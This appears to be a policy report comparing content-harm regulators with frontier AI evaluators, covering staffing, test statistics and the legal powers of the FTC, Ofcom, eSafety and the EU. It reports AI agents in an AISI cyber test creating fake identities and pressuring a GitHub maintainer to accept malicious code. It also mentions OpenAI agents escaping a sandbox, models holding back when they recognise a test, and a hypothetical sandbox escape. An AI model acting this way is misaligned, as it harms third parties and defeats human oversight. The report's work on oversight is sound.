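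The Commission answers that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds and that the office is growing. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported in July that another 38 people would begin monitoring AI companies. It is unclear whether Virkkunen's figure of 140 already included some of them. METR's inquiry at OpenAI also showed that a small team can achieve a good deal with proper access. So 40 capable people would be enough to investigate an incident, though probably not to test every important model before release.

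DG CONNECT's long experience with platforms did not supply the scarce staff the AI Office needed. The department had been enforcing the DSA for about a year when the Commission founded the AI Office, but it still had to recruit evaluators from outside, compete with London for them and wait two years to reach the planned headcount. Placing the AI Office inside DG CONNECT may have saved it some trouble with procedure, office space and legal advice.

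Political control is a harder problem, because hiring will not solve it. The AI Office and the DSA team are both part of the Commission rather than independent regulators. The Commission's politically appointed members take the final decisions, and they also negotiate trade and set industrial policy. According to the New York Times article that Uuk summarises, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had yet to decide whether to tighten AI regulation, given the harm it might do to Europe if other countries did not follow. US officials are also pressing the Commission to soften its enforcement of the DSA.

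Voss, a member of von der Leyen's own party, said this autumn that the Commission's working methods do not suit a technology as fast-moving as AI, and that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like. Virkkunen has replied to such doubts by insisting that AI must remain under human control and that the Commission will take all necessary steps to make companies comply.

Her position shows the difficulty. In the interview that TVN24 reports, she said the most important thing was to speed up the creation of European foundation models, so that Europe would not depend on American and Chinese ones. She is also responsible for policing the American and Chinese developers. She may keep the two roles separate, and the EU's courts can overturn a decision that the evidence does not support. But the courts can review only the cases that the Commission brings. If the Commission quietly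 dropped an inquiry into an American developer to protect a trade deal, or treated a European developer leniently, there might be no decision to challenge.

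## Trust-and-safety skills compared with frontier evaluation skills

DG CONNECT recruited model evaluators from outside, which was sensible if evaluation and platform enforcement need different skills, but a missed opportunity if they overlap.

### What trust and safety staff do

Trust and safety staff mostly deal with large amounts of material that other people have made. They routinely match uploads against the hashes of known illegal images. To catch altered copies, they use hashes that are similar for similar pictures, so someone has to decide how close two hashes must be to count as a match. A limit that is too loose flags innocent pictures, and one that is too strict misses cropped copies.

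Hashes can't find new material, so platforms also use classifiers, which are programs that score how likely an image or message is to break a rule. To test a classifier, an auditor has people label a sample without seeing the scores, then counts the illegal items the classifier missed and the lawful ones it flagged.

Suppose a classifier screens 1 million images, of which 1,000 are illegal. It catches 95% of the illegal images (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones.

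| | Illegal | Lawful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged images are illegal, so the classifier's precision is about 9%. The company could still truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate, but a program that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate. Because the base rate of illegal images is so low, even a small error rate on lawful ones produces far more false flags than correct ones. If 10,000 of the million images were illegal, the same classifier would have a precision of about 49%.

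No one can count errors until someone decides what is illegal, so policy specialists write rules for hard cases and check whether different reviewers apply them consistently. Testers of age checks concentrate on people just below and just above the limit, because almost any system can tell an eight-year-old from a forty-year-old. They also look for gaps, like the one Ofcom's staff found at X. Reviewers of risk assessments compare what a company wrote with what its product does and look for omissions, such as Grok's absence from X's reports.

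The people behind the worst material also respond to enforcement by changing their vocabulary, opening new accounts or moving to another service. Investigators track them through shared payment details or patterns of activity, and learn to distrust old test results.

### What frontier evaluators do

Frontier evaluators usually want to know the most a model can do. They find out through elicitation, which involves giving the model suitable tools, enough computing time, several attempts and, with the developer's agreement, fewer safeguards. Content-harm regulators are more interested in how a product behaves when the public uses it with its safeguards on.

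A poor result is therefore hard to interpret, because the model may be incapable or the test may have held it back. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tests in which each model could use only 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per task. This limit makes models comparable over time, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what they can do.

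Agent tests need a closed environment that is realistic enough to be informative and secure enough to contain the agent. Building one takes network engineers and security specialists as well as people who understand models.

Uplift studies measure how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. Researchers typically give the model to one group, give a control group ordinary tools such as a search engine, and compare the results. In biology, they cannot let volunteers attempt the dangerous task, so they have to choose a harmless task from which they can infer something about the dangerous one. In its advert *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, AISI asks for someone who can judge whether a model's success on a computer would carry over to a laboratory.

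A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Evaluators check for this by comparing its behaviour in artificial and realistic versions of a task and by reading its written reasoning, though neither method is conclusive. Auditors reviewing illegal photographs don't have this problem, because inspecting a photograph doesn't change it. Companies do sometimes behave better under inspection, which is a good reason for Ofcom to test products from its own accounts. But Ofcom's testers can hide their identities from a company, whereas an evaluator has to hide from the model that the whole situation is a test.

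Reviewing a safety case differs from reviewing a platform's risk assessment. Suppose a developer claims that its experimental agents cannot reach the internet and submits tests of the sandbox as evidence. A good platform reviewer would ask who ran the tests, when, and what failed. An experienced evaluator would also ask about the internal store from which agents fetch software, since OpenAI's agents got out through such a store.

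### AISI's cyber tests in 2026

AISI's easier cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve hidden data. Its harder tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model must carry out a long attack from start to finish.

In April AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a cyber range. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 runs, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

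The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network.

Three successes in ten runs suggest a success rate of 30%, but ten is a small sample. Statisticians express the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that should capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The textbook formula gives 0.3 ± 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 10), or about 2% to 58%. The Wilson interval is a better choice for small samples:

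centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.3), n is the number of runs (10) and z is 1.96. The centre is 0.356 and the half-width is 0.248, so the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. The model might therefore complete this attack as rarely as one time in nine, or more than half the time.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the textbook method for calculating confidence intervals on simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions, where they knew the true success rate. The intervals contained that rate less often than they should have. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses Wilson intervals for pass/fail results.

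The textbook formula works worst when a model passes or fails every run, because the interval then has zero width. If a model failed all ten runs, the textbook interval for its success rate would be exactly 0%, but the Wilson interval would reach 28%, which is far too high for an overseer to declare the model incapable.

By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, double the earlier version's observed success rate. If both versions had the same true success rate of about 45%, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 runs, which is more convincing evidence of progress.

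AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded that trend. However, only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so AISI could not measure the limit of the model's ability with these tests.

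AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two models had solved it by 1 December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models found attack routes nobody had planted, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts.

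| Range and month of report | Model | Runs completed successfully | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| The Last Ones, May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| The Last Ones, May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Cooling Tower, May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
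| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

The count of 11 leaves out a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run, which an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short. If AISI had counted it as a failure, the interval's lower bound would have been 65% instead of 74%.

The December result has larger weaknesses that no interval captures. A set-up error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the models also ran without their cyber safeguards and faced automated protection but no human security team. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can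 reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The Centre added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

### Statistical habits and new questions

Someone who has audited classifiers would already know to ask several of the right questions about these tests, such as how many runs there were, whether the evaluators dropped any, how the success rate depends on the pass mark, and what the sample represents. If Mythos Preview had completed 30 of 100 runs, the confidence interval would have narrowed to between 22% and 40%, but it would still describe one simulated network. Similarly, a million images from one platform reveal little about the images on another.

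Extra runs are fairly cheap. The median cost of a successful GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy was $429, according to Help Net Security, so 100 such runs would cost about $43,000. Building a second network to test whether the result holds elsewhere takes months of specialist work.

Base rates matter in frontier work too, especially when a developer searches its records for misbehaving agents. Anthropic says it has reviewed more than 100 million transcripts. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of 100 million harmless transcripts, staff would have a million false alarms to sort. Trust and safety teams have years of experience sorting such queues, and an overseer should ask how a developer sorted its own.

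Other problems would be unfamiliar. A classifier auditor rarely has to worry that one image will help the next one get through. But RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one model took advantage of progress a different model had already made on the same target. If evaluators don't reset the network properly, their ten runs aren't independent, and the Wilson confidence interval will be misleadingly narrow.

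Frontier tests also become obsolete quickly. RAND thinks models may be close to solving nearly all capture-the-flag challenges, and wants tests with active defenders. Content-harm staff have to update their classifiers as offenders adapt, but they don't usually spend five months building a test that becomes too easy before they publish the results.

### When AISI's own test went wrong

In July, agents in an AISI cyber test took harmful actions against real people and organisations. AISI had given them internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The test compared seven models on two cyber ranges over 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

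In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It has found no resulting harm.

A trust and safety investigator would recognise much of this case. Platforms have long dealt with fake accounts that support one another, and investigators know how to link these accounts, preserve the evidence and warn the people the accounts contacted. AISI did similar work with GitHub, removing what the agent had left behind and notifying users. It looked for other cases by combining automated scanning of transcripts with manual expert review, much as a large platform does with user reports.

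In the incident, one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. The 10 affected runs were therefore not independent, so 10 out of 122 is not a reliable rate of misbehaviour. Platform investigators make a similar correction when they discover that fifty abusive accounts belong to one person.

Explaining the agent's behaviour took different knowledge. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was acting on real people, or how far it thought the scenario was fictional, which are questions that someone investigating a human fraudster would not normally have to settle.

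AISI's specialists also made mistakes that a cautious product-safety team might have caught. They had not expected agents to use the internet against people, gave no specific instruction against it, and relied on general security monitoring that was not built to watch the test. Trust-and-safety teams routinely ask how someone might misuse a feature before switching it on. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs tests.

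### Where the two jobs overlap

Besides incident triage, the clearest overlap is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, for example by getting a chatbot to produce something it should refuse. Content-harm staff have done this with companion apps and image generators, and in September AISI was recruiting for a *Misuse Red Team*. Both kinds of tester have to think like a hostile user and record each attempt well enough for someone else to repeat it. The overlap ends when the tester needs expert knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer. An experienced moderator can tell whether a chatbot has sexualised a child, but probably not whether its advice on a virus is sound.

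Policy judgement also carries over. The work described in an AISI advert for a *Research Scientist* in chemical and biological work included considering what content a language model should refuse. Someone who has written moderation rules knows that vague rules produce inconsistent decisions and that strict rules block legitimate users, in this case scientists and students.

Frontier developers also need people to monitor their products for abuse, such as a network of accounts using a model for fraud. This is ordinary trust and safety work on a new kind of service, so an overseer could have former practitioners check it.

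Testing models for child sexual abuse material requires people with experience of such material, strict rules on who may see it, and support for staff who do. It also requires legal permission, since making an illegal image is generally a crime even for a tester. Content-harm regulators may well be ahead of frontier evaluators in this area. But testing whether a model will make these images reveals little about whether it can attack a network.

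### Recruitment, pay and career moves

AISI's biological-models advert, which closed in September, required hands-on experience with biological AI models, practical machine-learning skills and a good grasp of a field such as structural biology. The wider team includes virologists, bacteriologists, engineers, behavioural scientists and policy specialists. The advert lists defence and public-health bodies, universities, biotechnology firms and AI developers as useful places to have worked. It does not mention online-safety regulators or social media companies.

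The content-harm regulators look for a different mix of skills. Lawyers run FTC investigations with help from the Office of Technology, and eSafety needs people who can handle complaints and judge illegal material. Ofcom employs policy specialists, economists, technologists and former platform staff. The AI Office's safety unit has mostly technical staff and is much closer to AISI.

Most AISI offers for the biological post fall between £65,000 and £145,000. Normal civil-service salaries would not reach those figures, so AISI adds an allowance for technical talent. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a post in its offensive-security unit this June at £45,505 to £51,465. The jobs may differ in seniority, but even AISI's lowest band starts well above that range.

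Pay rules make it harder for some regulators to compete for staff. The FTC pays most staff on the US government's general pay scale, which tops out just below $200,000 a year, and the AI Office hired its first technology specialists as contract staff on fixed EU grades. eSafety's staff are public servants on Australian government pay scales. Ofcom is outside the civil service and has more freedom over pay. Frontier developers can outbid all of them, including AISI, for someone who cares mainly about money. If a government wanted Ofcom or eSafety to hire model evaluators, it could copy AISI's allowance without moving the work to AISI.

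Vetting also reduces the number of eligible candidates. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. But the biological post requires Developed Vetting, a high level of security clearance that usually requires about ten years' residence in Britain. Long-standing Ofcom employees may have an advantage there over an excellent researcher who has just moved to the country. AISI's cyber researchers must also expect to stay for at least 24 months, according to Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, which gives some idea of how long they need to become useful.

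Some well-known people have gone from social media to AI companies. Dave Willner helped write Facebook's early content rules and later led trust and safety at OpenAI. Ella Irwin led trust and safety at Twitter before joining Stability AI, which makes image generators. Their AI jobs dealt largely with product misuse. The people who built up AISI's research came from AI research instead. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Yarin Gal, its former research director, is a machine-learning professor at Oxford. Public examples of people moving from a content-harm regulator into capability evaluation are hard to find, perhaps because such moves get little publicity or because few people make them.

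### Whether the skills transfer

Supporters of transfer can point out that an overseer needs not only people who build tests but also investigators who notice when a company has left something out, statisticians who ask about unreported test runs, and people who expect users and companies to work around rules. Frontier evaluation is a young field in which particular tests quickly go out of date, so general measurement skills may stay useful longer than knowledge of any one test environment. The July incident suggests that evaluators would benefit from colleagues with more experience handling abuse. As agents start to create accounts and deceive strangers, some frontier incidents will look more like the cases that content-harm regulators already handle.

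The opposing view is that the most important decisions depend on the skills that content-harm investigators lack. Suppose a developer reports that its new model failed all ten runs of a cyber test. An investigator could establish that the runs took place and work out that the true success rate might still be as high as 28%. But that figure would be irrelevant if the developer had given the model too few tokens or poor tools, or if the model had recognised the test and held back, and the investigator might not notice either problem. Noticing them takes experience of how models behave when run properly, which training in statistics doesn't provide.

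The second argument is stronger for elicitation, containment, biological uplift and the technical parts of a safety case. AISI misjudged both the difficulty of Zero Energy and the danger of giving its agents internet access, so people new to the work should expect to do worse. The first argument is stronger for incident files, abuse monitoring and child-safety tests, and a frontier overseer should recruit from Ofcom or eSafety for that work. A sensible team for the Hugging Face case might have had two or three such investigators and several evaluators. The evaluators would have been much harder to hire, and an agency that filled their posts with retrained content specialists would have to rely on the developer or AISI to judge whether a test was any good.

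## Powers to compel information, inspect and stop

An evaluator with the skill to judge a test also needs a legal right to see it. METR read OpenAI's records at OpenAI's invitation, and AISI gets models from developers on similar terms. Content-harm regulators can compel answers, but their statutes limit that power to particular services or kinds of harm.

### The powers and their penalties

The table lists the main powers in five bodies of law. Where it gives two maximum amounts joined by "or", the higher one applies. A "skilled person" is an outside expert who reports to Ofcom at the company's expense. "Systemic risk" is the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

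| Power | Whom it covers | When the regulator can use it | Maximum penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC: Section 6(b) order | Most businesses | For a study, even if it suspects no breach | About $700 a day, after a 30-day warning |
| FTC: civil investigative demand | Anyone who may hold relevant evidence | While investigating possibly unlawful conduct | None until a court orders compliance, then contempt of court |
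| Ofcom: information notice | Operators of regulated services, and others who appear to hold the information | When it needs the information for online-safety work | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, and possible prosecution |
| Ofcom: remote viewing of a system or test | Operators of regulated services and some of their suppliers | For the same purposes, if proportionate | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, and possible prosecution |
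| Ofcom: skilled-person report | Operators of regulated services | To examine a possible breach or the risk of one | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
| Ofcom: inspection and audit | UK premises used to run a regulated service | To check compliance, with notice or a warrant | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, and possible prosecution |
| eSafety: transparency notice | Online services that Australians can use | To check the government's safety expectations | A$825,000 per contravention |
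| DSA Article 40: access to data | Very large platforms and search engines | To check compliance | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| DSA Article 67: information request | Those companies, and businesses likely to know about a suspected breach | To investigate or supervise | 1% of turnover, plus 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay |
| DSA Article 69: inspection | Premises of very large platforms and search engines | By Commission decision | 1% of turnover, plus 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay |
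| DSA Article 72: access to databases and algorithms | Very large platforms and search engines | To monitor compliance | 1% of turnover |
| AI Act Article 91: documents and information | Developers of general-purpose models | To assess compliance | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| AI Act Article 92: model evaluation | Developers of general-purpose models | When documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
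| AI Act Article 93: corrective measures | Developers of general-purpose models | When "necessary and appropriate" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

The penalties for ignoring a demand differ enormously. A developer with revenue of $20 billion that ignored a 6(b) order for a year would owe roughly $255,500 (365 × $700), although the government could also ask a court to order an answer. Under the DSA, the Commission could fine the same developer $200 million and add about $2.7 million for each day of delay. The maximum would be $600 million under the AI Act and $2 billion under the British Act.

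*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower cap on fines, 1% of turnover, for AI developers that refuse information or access. This appears to be a mistake, because the European Commission's *Article 101* gives the same 3% cap for withholding documents, refusing model access and ignoring measures.

Actual fines for missing or false information have been far smaller. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days, making a maximum of £26,000. 4chan's lawyers said it would not pay. Under older rules for video-sharing services, Ofcom fined TikTok £1.875 million in 2024 for inaccurate information about its parental controls, and the operator of OnlyFans £1.05 million in 2025 for inaccurate information about its age checks.

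In 2024 the European Commission fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million because an employee had deleted WhatsApp messages during a competition inspection. The inspection powers in the Digital Services Act closely resemble those in competition law, so a platform that deleted a chatbot's logs during an inspection could expect a similar penalty.

### How a demand works

Section 102 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires an Ofcom information notice to state what Ofcom wants, why, in what form and by when, and what happens if the recipient does not comply. The Act sets no standard deadline. Ofcom usually sends a draft first, so the company can object that a request is unclear or the deadline too short. Ofcom can also require the company to name a senior manager responsible for the answer. If the company fails to comply and that manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent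 the failure, the manager can face prosecution and up to two years in prison.

Ofcom can also make a company produce information that doesn't exist yet. Under section 100 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, its staff can watch remotely while a service's algorithms operate or while the company runs a test. For example, Ofcom could have X test Grok on its platform with a few hundred requests the chatbot should refuse, and watch how many it fulfilled. Ofcom's *Statement* explains that when the regulator finished its guidance on these powers, it added detail on when it would require tests and use datasets in them, and on the security of companies' systems. The finished guidance, *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance*, is non-binding.

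This power is the closest thing in content-harm law to a capability evaluation, and a legislature writing a frontier statute could usefully copy it. But the company runs the test, and Ofcom's demand has to be proportionate to how it will use the results. Ofcom could easily justify a demand to see whether X's safeguards stop illegal images, but probably not one to see whether Grok can attack a power station, because none of its online-safety tasks requires the answer.

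The FTC's civil investigative demands work more slowly but cover a wider range of subjects. The FTC can ask for documents, written answers and sworn testimony. Its staff usually negotiate the details with the company's lawyers, and the company has up to 20 days to ask the Commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. Judges mostly consider whether the FTC has authority to investigate the subject and whether the demand is relevant and not too burdensome. A developer would often lose in court, but the case could delay compliance by several months.

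The AI Office prefers to begin with technical compliance dialogues, which the European Commission describes as "a first tool of choice", and the Commission expects to use formal powers where those fail. The next step is a demand for documents. According to Mätzler, the first such letters to model developers, in August, were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for finished AI systems, a company has no obligation to answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading reply. That freedom not to answer may not apply to model developers, because the European Commission's *Article 91* says the developer "shall supply the information requested" and makes no exception for simple requests.

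If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 after consulting the AI Board. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the access the Office can demand, including access to source code, the computers that host the model, and the model's weights (the numbers it acquires in training that determine its behaviour). Evaluators can also inspect and change the system's state while they use the model. The Commission can ask for everything that the developer's employees can access.

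This is by far the strongest power in the table for a frontier overseer. An evaluator with an employee's access could do the full elicitation that AISI's researchers can do only when a developer agrees.

The power is especially valuable because so much else depends on what developers report. In November, several campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers wrote to EU leaders that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Article 92 gives the AI Office the legal right to do some of this checking, but the office has not yet announced an evaluation.

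The Commission can make a developer switch off the logs that would record the evaluators' activity. This is sensible, since a developer that saw the tests could learn what the AI Office suspected, or train its next model to pass them. But it is risky with an agent that can act on its own. When AISI's agents began deceiving strangers in July, researchers needed the transcripts to work out what had happened. The Commission should therefore keep its own logs whenever it makes a developer switch theirs off.

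The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access, but Articles 91 to 93 give it no right to enter premises or seize a model. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of no more than 50 pages. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market.

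### What frontier oversight needs

An overseer of frontier models would need access to a model before release and without its public safeguards, and to logs from training and internal use. It would also need details of security, interviews with staff, and the power to pause work. The next table shows how far each agency's powers meet those needs. In the AI Office's column, "covered" means that the AI Act applies to the model.

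| Need | FTC | Ofcom | eSafety | DSA teams | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model access before release | No | No | No | No | Yes, if covered |
| Version without public safeguards | No | Unclear | No | Unclear | Yes, if covered |
| Training and internal-use logs | If relevant to a possible consumer-law breach | If relevant to a regulated service | If relevant to a service Australians use | If relevant to a very large platform or search engine | Yes, if covered |
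| Security details | If relevant to a possible consumer-law breach | If relevant to a regulated service | If relevant to a service Australians use | If relevant to a very large platform or search engine | Yes, if covered |
| Staff interviews | Yes, under oath | Yes, during an investigation | Yes, during an investigation | Voluntary, apart from questions during an inspection | No express power |
| Pause in training or internal use | Only by court order | No | No | No | No express power |

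The two "unclear" entries concern tests of a public product. Ofcom might persuade a company to run a test with one filter off to measure the filter's effect, and the DSA team might ask for the same when it examines a platform's algorithms. It is unclear under either statute whether a company would have to agree.

The AI Office has no power to question staff, which is a weakness. In the Hugging Face case, investigators needed to know who read the security alert of 27 June and why the on-call staff let the test continue. The AI Office could send OpenAI written questions, but lawyers would draft the replies. The FTC could question staff under oath and ask follow-up questions immediately. Ofcom can also require interviews with a company's employees, but only when investigating a service it regulates.

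None of the laws in the table contains an express power to halt training. *Article 93* allows the European Commission to restrict the supply of a model, or to have its developer withdraw or recall it, but those measures suit a product that customers already have. Another clause lets the Commission require "mitigation measures" after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. Halting a dangerous training run would arguably be such a measure, but the developer could dispute that. The Commission would also have to finish an evaluation first, and the run could easily be over by then.

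The clause that lets the Commission order a developer to comply with its duties mentions Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documents, copyright and representatives in the EU. It oddly omits Article 55, which contains the duties on security and on reducing systemic risk. The Commission can fine a developer for breaching Article 55, but to order better containment it would probably have to use the clause on mitigation measures, which requires an evaluation.

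A developer may prefer to propose its own changes. If it commits to reducing a systemic risk, the Commission can make the commitment binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies often settle cases this way. A commitment not to run certain agents without live monitoring could work well because it would also apply to future models and the Commission could reopen the case if the developer broke it.

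### An unreleased model that escapes

Suppose an American company builds an experimental model that it does not plan to release. Only its researchers in California use it. During a test of its hacking ability, the model escapes its sandbox and breaks into another company's servers, much as OpenAI's agents did. A regulator wants to read the logs, test the model and stop the run.

The FTC could probably get the logs. It can demand information related to a possible unfair or deceptive practice, even if the model is not a product and nobody outside the company uses it. The company's security promises to its customers might be enough to justify a demand. Testing the model would be harder. The FTC might demand a copy as evidence, but no rule obliges a company to let the government run tests on its systems. To stop the run, the FTC would have to convince a federal judge that the company was breaking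 the law or about to, and it would have trouble showing injury to consumers. In a strong case, a judge can issue a temporary order within days. The FTC has also made companies delete models in settlements, including the photo app Everalbum in 2021, but Everalbum had allegedly built its models by misusing customers' photos.

Ofcom's information powers would not help it investigate AI agents used only inside a laboratory. The Online Safety Act lets Ofcom send notices to anyone who appears to have information it needs for its online-safety work. That could include an AI laboratory, but the information must relate to regulated services. The Act exempts services that a business provides only as an internal tool, so the message board that OpenAI's agents set up for themselves would not give Ofcom grounds to demand information.

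The result would change if the company gave some British customers the same model inside a social app. The app would be a regulated service, so Ofcom could demand logs relevant to the risk of illegal content and watch a test. It still could not stop the run in California, because its court orders only restrict a service's access to money or to British users.

eSafety would have the same difficulty as Ofcom, because the model provides no service to Australians. The DSA team could not use its powers either unless the model had some connection with a very large platform or search engine. OpenAI now runs one, but that does not bring all of its research under the DSA. If OpenAI used the experimental model to rank ChatGPT's search results, the Commission could ask how it worked. If the model only took hacking tests, the Commission would have trouble connecting it to any duty under the DSA.

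Pistillo (2025) concludes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that the Act sometimes applies to models that a company uses only internally. But research, testing and development before a company puts a system into use arguably fall outside the Act, which also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. Both exceptions seem to fit the Californian experiment, so the AI Office probably could not demand logs, require a test or order a stop.

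Suppose the company's engineers in Dublin start using the model to write software. Pistillo argues that this could count as putting an AI system into service "for own use in the Union". The Act would then treat the model inside that system as on the market, and the AI Office could use Articles 91 and 92. If the Dublin engineers relied on the system's output, the Act might apply to the system even if the model stayed in California.

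Pistillo's reading is plausible, but he acknowledges that the question is open. An explanatory passage in the Act says that the duties for models do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The company would cite that passage, and the AI Office could reply that software for the company's next commercial model is essential to a product. A model that breaks into computers could come within the law because it had also helped someone in Dublin with their code, though that would be a strange result.

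The AI Office might also reach the experiment through the company's released models. For a model the Act covers, the systemic-risk duties begin during development. Virkkunen has said the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). If the escaped model were an early version of a future product, the AI Office would have a good argument for seeing its test records. The argument would be much weaker for a prototype the company never meant to sell.

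OpenAI may have taken a cautious view of this question. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to a report that the company notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act. According to Uuk, the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. Neither the notification nor the Commission's questions settle what the law requires, because a company can report an incident or answer a question without accepting that it had to.

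A legislature could remove most of the doubt by naming internal use in the statute. Pistillo points to California's SB 53, which expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. He also cites a METR estimate that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. An overseer whose powers begin at release would therefore tend to miss the most capable models while they were new.

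### Foreign companies, trade secrets and dangerous files

The FTC has an advantage over the other agencies because many leading developers have their headquarters, staff and computers in the United States. The AI Act applies to foreign developers that place models on the EU market and generally requires them to appoint a representative there. The representative can receive letters and pass on documents but does not control the developer's computers abroad. Ofcom can demand documents from abroad but can inspect only British premises. 4chan, which has no offices in Britain, responded to Ofcom by suing it in an American court.

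A company with valuable European customers has much more reason to comply than 4chan had. Before the AI Office's powers began, the Commission had to rely on developers' goodwill. In May OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while Anthropic had made no such offer for Mythos after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission can now demand access to a model that the Act covers and fine a developer that refuses. The threat of a fine would be weaker against a company that kept its best model out of Europe.

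Trade secrets rarely excuse a company from answering a regulator, but they limit who else can see the answer. Under the Commission's rules for AI Act cases, a company facing a fine can have outside lawyers and technical experts read confidential documents that others supplied, while its own employees see redacted versions. If a supplier of documents does not identify its secrets when asked, the Commission may treat the material as non-confidential. Under Article 40 of the DSA, a platform has 15 days to ask for changes to a request for researcher access if that access would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness.

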